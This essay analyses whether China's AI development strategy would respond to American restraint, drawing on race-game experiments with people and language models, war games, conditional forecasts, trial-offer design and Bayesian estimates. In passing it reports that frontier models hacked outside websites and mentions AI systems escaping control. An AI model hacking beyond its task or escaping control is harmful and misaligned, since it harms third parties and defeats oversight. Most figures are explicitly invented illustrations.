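| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

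A player who had to make the same choice in every round would do best to be unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, whatever the opponent did, and to match the opponent when it was 60% or 90%. But a player who can switch between rounds is strongly tempted to exploit an opponent who never retaliates, because a single unsafe round wins the whole prize at little risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the results didn't support them. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The payoffs may explain the first result. A player who needs only one unsafe round to win runs a 10% risk in one treatment and a 7% risk in the other, so the two treatments barely differ for that player. The researchers later added the treatment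 with a maximum risk of 10%.

They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. For a player who had just chosen safe development and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

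The finding in the title is less secure. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

On average, these players behaved like reactive rivals. But the researchers warn that the associations aren't causal effects, because an opponent's latest move partly responds to the player's earlier moves. An experimenter could fix this by having people play against a program that moves at random.

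### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with the same payoffs, prize and risk of a setback. The table shows how often the models and the human players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
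| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people's games covered all eleven. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing safe development. The models also differed in what they responded to. The best predictor was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

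A model can make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models probably do better.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using a different payoff rule. If k of N players are safe, then

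$$\text{safe payoff} = \frac{4}{D} - 1, \qquad \text{unsafe payoff} = \frac{6}{D}, \qquad D = k + 1.5(N - k)$$

With three players, a lone unsafe player earns 1.71 in the round and the two safe players earn 0.14 each. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, those rates rose to 50% when last and 63% when leading. If a language model were asked to play Xi Jinping, its answer would therefore probably depend heavily on how the prompt described him.

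Neither study is much evidence about how governments behave. In the game, the danger falls only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm both countries. Players also see the rival's last move immediately and without error, which no government can do. Each player is a single volunteer, with no ministries, companies or voters to satisfy. The results make it a little more plausible that competitors match each other's risks, but they should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely China is to do so.

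### War games

War games use people who know more about governments. The research organisation RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the president's national security adviser then leads them in deciding what to do. According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. These totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per session.

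The exercises are about American decisions, so they are better for learning how Washington might react to a crisis than how Beijing would. They might be more useful to a Chinese analyst than to an American one.

A game's design can also determine its outcome. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Human players may be less sensitive to deadlines, but a war game in which China has two years to catch up could easily end differently from one in which it has six months.

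A war game would be a better test of premise 4 if the organisers ran the same scenario many times and tossed a coin each time to decide whether the United States slowed down. Suppose specialists on Chinese politics played Beijing in 20 such games, and delayed China's next big training run in six of the ten games with an American slowdown and two of the ten without one. The coin toss would rule out most explanations for the gap other than the slowdown, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 8% of the time. Even a much clearer result would show only how specialists expect Beijing to behave.

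### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability that a rival will do something if we take a particular step. As with the earlier questions about a binding American limit, the difference between this probability and the forecast without the step may not be the step's effect, because an AI accident could lead both governments to slow down. Using the difference to estimate the effect can therefore produce a large error even when both forecasts are accurate.

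Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. If it happens, the United States has a 60% chance of slowing down and China has a 50% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 5% for the United States and 10% for China. In this example, China ignores what the United States does.

| | US slows down | US doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, with an accident | 12% | 8% |
| Probability, without an accident | 4% | 76% |
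| Chance that China slows down | 40% | 14% |

In this example, perfect forecasters would correctly say that China is 26 percentage points more likely to slow down if the United States does, even though the American decision has no effect on China's. Three-quarters of American slowdowns follow an accident, and the accident also frightens Chinese leaders into slowing down.

The error can also go the other way. Washington might slow down only after learning that China had fallen far behind, just when Chinese companies were working hardest to catch up. Readers of the forecasts could then wrongly conclude that American restraint makes China speed up. Or Washington might slow down only after Beijing had privately agreed to do the same. The forecasts would then reflect a successful deal and provide no evidence about unilateral restraint.

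If both questions assume an accident, the forecast is 50% either way and the false effect disappears, but this works only for circumstances that someone thought to mention. Another remedy is to ask about a slowdown with a cause unrelated to China, such as an American court order that stops large training runs. The cleanest method would be a public lottery to decide whether a government takes the step. Presidents are unlikely to accept that for a major decision, but they might for the starting date of a small one.

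Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question that will probably never be scored. If there is a 5% chance that the United States will slow down, there is a 95% chance that a forecast of what China would do in response can't be scored. It would therefore take a long time to find out which forecasters are good at such questions.

### How to make a trial offer

With a trial offer, the side making it chooses the step and its timing, so it can avoid acting in the middle of an accident or a trade dispute. The procedure is fairly simple:

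1. Choose a step that is small enough to reverse but large enough for the rival to notice.
2. State what you want in return, and by when.
3. Make sure that each side can check what the other does.
4. Add no new pressure before the deadline.
5. Write down beforehand what each possible answer would mean.

Suppose the US government arranged for the leading American AI companies to wait six weeks before starting any training run larger than any they had done before. Anthropic has already delayed its next frontier model by at least that long on its own. Washington would ask Beijing to have DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba begin the same wait within two months. Inspectors accepted by both governments would check records of chip use to confirm that the companies had waited. The American wait would end on schedule whatever Beijing said.

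The request concerns training runs because Chinese companies and officials decide when those start. Asking for slower Chinese progress would be a mistake, because the AI Futures Project expects American pacing to slow it anyway.

The table shows what an analyst might write down before making this offer. The probabilities are invented, and the last column assumes a starting probability of 50%.

| China's answer | Probability if fixed | Probability if reactive | Likelihood ratio | New probability of a fixed rival |
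|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, and inspectors confirm it | 5% | 35% | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Proposes a different limit that inspectors could check | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Says it will wait but refuses inspectors | 25% | 15% | 1.7 | 62.5% |
| Refuses or doesn't reply | 55% | 15% | 3.7 | 79% |
| Brings its own training runs forward | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |

Agreeing on the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. Otherwise, people who want to race will treat even a counter-offer as a refusal, while those who want to slow down will explain away a real refusal as a negotiating position. In the last row, a reactive China would be exploiting the opening.

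China might ignore a small step but match a large one, so Washington should also say what larger step could follow if the small one succeeds.

It is easy to leave the request and the deadline out of a trial offer. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models in July 2026 after their models had hacked outside websites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, but the release isn't evidence of how Moonshot responds to restraint, because nobody had asked it for anything and its model must have been nearly finished.

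Rival companies can also make the mistake of not specifying what they want from each other. When Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, it didn't ask OpenAI to give evaluators a particular kind of access by a particular date. If it had, there would be less argument about whether OpenAI's more limited arrangement matches Anthropic's promise.

### A proposal for the September talks

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested five things that the two governments could agree on in September:

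- an emergency channel for AI safety
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would call for pacing
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The think tank argued that this required self-interest but not trust. In its view, the Communist Party probably thinks it has Chinese laboratories under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. If so, Beijing would want to know what Washington was doing about that risk.

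The two governments agreed to a channel and more talks, but this is little evidence about China's pace. The proposal on research is closer to a trial offer, because the Center for American Progress considered what would happen if only the United States kept its side. It thought publishing the research might still be worthwhile, since Chinese companies could build it into the open models they release to everyone.

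Exchanging safety research is safe for the United States but a poor test of whether China's pace depends on American actions. Even if it doesn't, China would be glad to read American safety research and could publish some of its own without slowing down. Outsiders also can't see what a laboratory keeps back. The working group could get a better test by asking for limits on training that inspectors can check.

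Beijing had signalled its own conditions before the talks. In a post, China's state broadcaster asked the United States to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and to prove first that any rules also bind American companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition already. An Illinois law, for example, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But in the passages the think tank quotes, the broadcaster doesn't say what China would do once the condition was met, or by when, so American negotiators could ask.

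### Keeping pressure out of the test

Pressure can spoil an experiment by making the rival's reply hard to interpret. Amodei wasn't running an experiment when he combined pacing with tighter chip limits, but Beijing's reply illustrates the problem, since it could have come from a rival whose strategy depends on what you do or from one whose strategy doesn't.

Suppose American pacing alone would lead Chinese companies to cut their planned training by 10%, while new chip limits alone would lead them to raise it by 15% to avoid falling behind. (Both figures are invented.) If the two effects simply add up, an observer would see a 5% increase and conclude that China exploits restraint. If the chip limits instead left Chinese companies unable to carry out their planned training, Washington might wrongly think they were holding back in return.

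Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls protect the lead that makes a slowdown feasible, which is roughly Anthropic's position. But a trial offer doesn't require lifting any controls. Washington would only have to avoid tightening them until the offer's deadline passes. If it can't wait that long, it should postpone the offer.

A short truce over chips won't solve a related problem. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders who thought a trial offer was a step towards that advantage might refuse it even if they would welcome a limit that left the two countries level.

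Pressure doesn't prevent every agreement. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but Trump and Xi still agreed there to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. If Xi had rejected a limit on training runs that week, however, nobody could have told whether he objected to the limit itself or was responding to the chip rules.

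### Cheating and stalling

China might only pretend to comply with a trial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the scale of training and verifying the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Inspectors could run similar checks during a trial, at least on the chips they know about. A short trial also limits what China could gain by cheating. If it hid a fifth of its computing power for six weeks, the hidden chips could do only about eight days' worth of its normal computing. Research on better training methods is harder to detect because it needs far fewer chips, and the proposed agreement relies on legal bans to stop the dangerous kinds.

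A more serious worry is that China could comply honestly for six weeks to win a much longer American slowdown, and then break its word. Even a rival that intends to race loses little by waiting briefly, so a match lowers the probability of a fixed rival to 12.5% in the table rather than to zero. For the same reason, each later step should be longer and come with closer inspection. American companies could use the same tactic, so Beijing has as much reason as Washington to insist on these terms.

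Finally, China might use the time to catch up. The wait would shorten the US lead by at most six weeks, and probably less, because researchers could prepare the next run and study existing models in the meantime. With a lead of several months, the United States could accept that loss once or twice but not repeatedly. China might also try to prolong the wait by asking for clarifications or promising to admit inspectors next month. Washington can guard against that by extending the wait only after inspectors have confirmed that China is waiting too.

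Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. That is too soon to arrange inspections, but either leader could ask whether the other's country would consider a matched wait.

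## Combining the evidence into a probability

Whether a trial offer is worth making depends on what the analyst already believes and on whether the rival's answer could change the decision. Suppose an American analyst is 60% confident that China's AI strategy is fixed, near the middle of the range that the record of arms races supports. The events below resemble those of autumn 2026, but all the likelihoods are invented.

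### From headlines to a decision

A probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1. The analyst multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of news:

| Evidence | Probability if fixed | Probability if reactive | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a fixed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 1.50 | 60% |
| China publicly refuses to slow down | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 64% |
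| Chinese AI budgets rise | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 2.14 | 68% |
| China agrees to a dialogue on AI safety | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 62% |

Months of news have moved the estimate by two percentage points. The refusals and the budgets raised it a little, and the dialogue reversed most of that increase. A reactive China that saw the United States developing AI at full speed would probably have done all of these things too.

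Suppose Washington makes a trial offer with inspections. A fixed China would refuse it 95% of the time and a reactive China 30% of the time. A refusal multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30 and raises the probability that China is fixed to 84%. An acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.70 and lowers that probability to 10%.

With the losses assumed in the earlier worked example, racing is the better choice only if the probability is above 78%. At 62%, the United States should pace and switch to racing if China refuses the offer.

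The same losses can be used to value the offer. Pacing at 62% has an expected loss of 26.2. If Washington makes the offer first, China has a 70% chance of refusing, in which case the United States races and has an expected loss of 30. China has a 30% chance of accepting, in which case the United States paces and has an expected loss of 14.4. The average is 25.3, so the offer is worth about 0.85. Knowing China's type for certain would be worth about 3.1. In that example, the United States would lose roughly 0.85 if its chance of finishing first fell by two percentage points, so the offer is worth making only if it lowers that chance by no more than about two points.

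This result depends on how often a reactive China would refuse the offer. If it would refuse more than about 42% of the time, a refusal would leave the estimate below 78%, and the United States should pace whatever China answers. A reactive China might well refuse that often if it thought the offer was a trick, or if Washington announced new chip controls in the same week.

### Starting from a different estimate

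Other analysts could reasonably start anywhere between about 35% and 80%. The table applies the same likelihoods to five starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | After the headlines | If China refuses the offer | If China accepts | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 37% | 65% | 4% | 0 |
| 50% | 52% | 77% | 7% | 0 |
| 60% | 62% | 84% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 71% | 89% | 15% | 1.8 |
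| 80% | 81% | 93% | 23% | 2.2 |

The offer is worth the most to the analyst who starts at 80%, because that analyst would otherwise race and an acceptance would prevent a large mistake. Apart from any benefit of the matched wait itself, the offer is worth nothing to anyone who starts below about 52%, because they would pace even after a refusal. Only someone who starts above about 98% would race even after an acceptance.

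An acceptance would also lead all five analysts to favour pacing, while a refusal would leave them divided, with two still below the threshold.

The threshold can also change. In the earlier example, it was about 62% if a reactive China might exploit an opening. The analyst who started at 60% is almost exactly at that threshold after reading the headlines, so racing and pacing look equally good, and the offer is worth about 2.

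### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information, but repeated reports of the same speech don't. An analyst who read six articles about the Chinese refusal and multiplied by 1.19 for each would end up at 79% after all the headlines, instead of 62%. Counting the speech six times would put the probability just over the threshold and lead the analyst to recommend racing.

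Different events can overlap too. A government that has decided to push ahead with AI will probably both refuse to slow down and raise its budgets, so higher budgets are less surprising after a refusal. Suppose that after a refusal, budgets rise 92% of the time if China is fixed and 85% of the time if it is reactive. The ratio for budgets falls from 1.20 to 1.08, and the final estimate is 59%. The three headlines together now count very slightly against a fixed China, whereas they counted in favor of one when treated as independent.

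*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, found a less obvious version of this mistake in American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. An analyst of China could do the same by assuming that Beijing is racing, concluding that it must have secret data centres, and then citing those data centres as evidence that it is racing.

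### Common ways of misjudging a rival

The calculated probability is only as good as the likelihoods used, and people tend to get those wrong in predictable ways. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) counts misjudging how others will react to one's own policies as a form of misperception. Many of the reasons for this error are among the fourteen hypotheses in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968).

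Governments see their rivals as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know how much bargaining and confusion go into their own government's policies, but they see only the results of another's, and they look for a plan that would explain those results. They may also mistake one ministry for the whole government. In 1918, Allied governments misjudged Japan's plans for Siberia partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who was in a minority. An American today could easily mistake a Moonshot release, a Chinese city's research subsidy and a foreign ministry remark for parts of one strategy. The Chinese commentators Qi quotes make the same mistake about the United States when they treat Amodei's call to slow down and Trump's refusal as one policy.

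Jervis also thought that when a rival does what we want, we tend to think we caused it, but when it does something we don't want, we attribute that to its own motives and overlook the possibility that it is afraid of us. Many Americans think China's conduct forced them to impose chip controls, but see China's ban on selling gallium as a sign of Chinese ambition. Chinese officials can tell the same story with the roles reversed. This habit makes an unfriendly rival seem less responsive to our actions than it is. It can also make us overestimate our influence, for instance if Washington took credit for a Chinese slowdown that a chip shortage had caused.

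A rival may also care about a different risk from the one you offer to reduce. A column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI. If so, a reactive China might reject an offer about loss of control but accept one about cyberattacks, and an analyst who had seen only the first offer would wrongly conclude that China's strategy was fixed.

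Jervis' last hypothesis is that people overlook how well their evidence fits other theories. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was the same whether they were making for the Atlantic or invading Norway, so their movements seemed to confirm what Britain and Norway already believed. News of China's AI build-up can mislead in the same way while the United States is developing AI at full speed, because China could be responding to the United States or could be building up regardless.

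An analyst can be right without having reasoned well. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous German act to his existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be correct. We would need a record of many forecasts to tell whether an analyst of China has good judgement or a lucky starting estimate.

#### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

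Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons.

Both habits had mixed results. Reagan's private meetings with Gorbachev helped him recognise that Soviet intentions had changed, but Chamberlain repeatedly cited private assurances from Hitler that proved false. Counting weapons did no better in that case. In April 1938, the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

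Some officials didn't change their minds at all, in effect giving strong evidence a likelihood ratio of one. Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist after Gorbachev made concessions that required major sacrifices. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought it was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

American judgements of China could go wrong in both these ways. Trump has met Xi twice this autumn and may trust the impression he formed, while the agencies may focus on the chips and data centres they can count.

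#### Planning for the worst

Many officials would say it is safer to assume that a rival's strategy is fixed. Jervis found that decision-makers often feel they are being cautious when they treat a state whose intentions are unclear as hostile, and he didn't think this was always a mistake. If trusting a hostile state would do far more harm than quarrelling with a harmless one, suspicion may be the better policy even when the state is probably harmless.

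But the 78% threshold already reflects that danger. An analyst whose estimate is 62% but who reports 80% "to be safe" counts it twice, which changes the recommendation from pacing to racing.

The safe choice also isn't obvious. In the worked example, someone who looks only at the worst case will race, because racing has the slightly smaller maximum expected loss. Someone who wants to avoid the biggest mistake will pace, because racing against a reactive China is the worse error. Neither rule uses the probability that China is reactive, so someone who follows either has no reason to collect evidence about China.

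### Companies that gain from the race

Some people who say that China will never slow down make money from the policies that seem to follow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this use of the argument back almost a decade. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The following year, Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action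 Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of requests such as looser copyright rules for training data.

Political groups have since used the argument in election campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political committees whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of the network's advertisements praised a candidate for Congress for supporting technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI.

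An offshoot called Build American AI campaigns for federal AI rules in place of state ones, as Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED that it was also paying social media influencers. According to a copy of that article, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, the first phase promoted American AI and the second was entirely about China. *The Bad Place*, which summarises the article, reports pay of $5,000 or more per post and a denial that OpenAI or Palantir directly supported the campaign.

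This is good evidence that companies find the race useful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has also led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, and China's targets for putting AI into factories don't depend on who pays for the advertisements. If a company would say that China will carry on whether the claim was true or false, its statement has a likelihood ratio of one. The analyst should then ignore the statement rather than count it as evidence that China is reactive.

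Companies' commercial interests don't all favour the same policy either. Anthropic argued in July for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. An essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to general AI is mainly among American companies. If so, a company worried about its American competitors might still prefer to talk about China, because beating China sounds more patriotic.

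Those who want to slow down have interests too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) goes much further, claiming that the executives' real aim is to keep their hold on the market. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. An analyst who gives the super PAC less weight because of its motives should do the same with those who want to slow down.

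The lobbying may also change how China answers an American offer. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) used the WIRED story to argue that Americans are hyping a Chinese AI threat. If Chinese leaders believe that lobbyists manufactured American fears, even a reactive China is more likely to see a trial offer as a trick and refuse it. A refusal would then be weaker evidence that China's strategy is fixed.

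### How the belief can make itself true

While the United States races, a reactive China races too, so a mistaken belief that China's strategy is fixed can go untested for years. Acting on that belief can also change China's strategy. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a later meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests how a reactive government could become a fixed one, as the officials who would have responded to American restraint lose influence.

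Suppose that each year of American racing removes a fifth of the remaining chance that China is reactive (an invented rate). Starting from 62%, the probability that China is fixed would rise to 75% after two years and 80% after three, which is over the threshold. The people who had said all along that China was fixed would then be right, partly because the United States had acted on their advice.

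*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other, and warns that China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to general AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

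Jervis criticised Osgood and others who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, because they assumed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with the status quo and offered little evidence for it. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes that China would be content to hold back if America stopped frightening it. China's chip subsidies and its 2017 AI plan came before the 2022 export controls, so American policy didn't create China's strategy, though it may have hardened it.

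### Checks before acting on the estimate

JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends asking analysts which observable commitments their judgement rests on and what they would have to see to change it. Applied to a rival's AI strategy, that advice and the errors above suggest these checks:

- Write down the starting estimate, and the past cases behind it, before looking at the news.
- For each piece of evidence, ask how often a reactive rival would have produced it.
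- Trace every report back to the original speech or decision, and count that once.
- Name the person or body that acted, and check whether it could commit the rest of the government or company.
- Ignore claims that the speaker would make whether or not they were true, including those you agree with.
- Keep the costs of a mistake out of the probability.
- Say in advance what would move the estimate across the threshold, and keep score of past forecasts.
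- Argue the case from the rival's side, using the same likelihoods.

For the last check, a Chinese analyst who started at 60% would have seen the American president refuse to slow down, American AI budgets rise, and Washington agree to a dialogue. With the same likelihoods, that analyst would also arrive at 62%. An American might object that Washington would respond to a real Chinese limit whatever the president says in public, but a Chinese official could say the same about Beijing.

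The two governments might still act differently on the same probability. China is behind, so its threshold for racing should be lower. If that threshold were 55% (an invented figure), Beijing would race at 62%, while Washington, with a threshold of 78%, would pace. China would then appear to Americans to be racing regardless of what they did, even though it would have slowed down if it had been more confident that they would too.
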